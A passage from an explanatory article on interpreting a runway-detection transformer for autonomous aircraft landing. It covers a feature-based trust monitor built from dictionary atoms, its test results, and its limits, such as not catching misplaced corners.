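This is encouraging, but the measure failed to separate a usable network from a much worse one. A second network, trained from scratch, scored 80 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the first network's score, but its median error in locating the corners was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Errors above two pixels can put the aircraft's calculated position off by hundreds of metres. The definition of content is also loose. An atom that responds to grass could be equally common in all four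 sources, and so count as content, without helping to find the runway.

Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor that checks, for each image, whether the network has found the features it needs. It calculates the probability that the network's answer deserves trust as

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …),

where σ is the sigmoid function and aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 if not. The weights βⱼ cannot be negative and b cannot be positive, so the monitor rejects an image by default and accepts it only if enough of the right atoms are active. In one version it uses just 34 of the 512 atoms, which an engineer could inspect one by one.

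To test the monitor, the researchers took crops that contained the runway and crops from the same images that left out all four of its corners. When given one crop of each kind, the monitor scored the one with the runway higher 96 per cent of the time. But a missing runway is a fairly easy failure to detect. The test did not cover the more dangerous case in which the runway is visible and the network puts the corners in the wrong place.

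The size of the network was no obstacle to this analysis. The researchers broke down all 12 million patches from 47,472 test images, using a network about 300 times as large as the transformers in the verification competition. The architecture was more of a problem. Earlier work on the same landing task used a convolutional network, but the researchers switched to a transformer because its activations are easier to separate into meaningful parts. Xwing's detector is convolutional, so its engineers would have to adapt the method or change the network.
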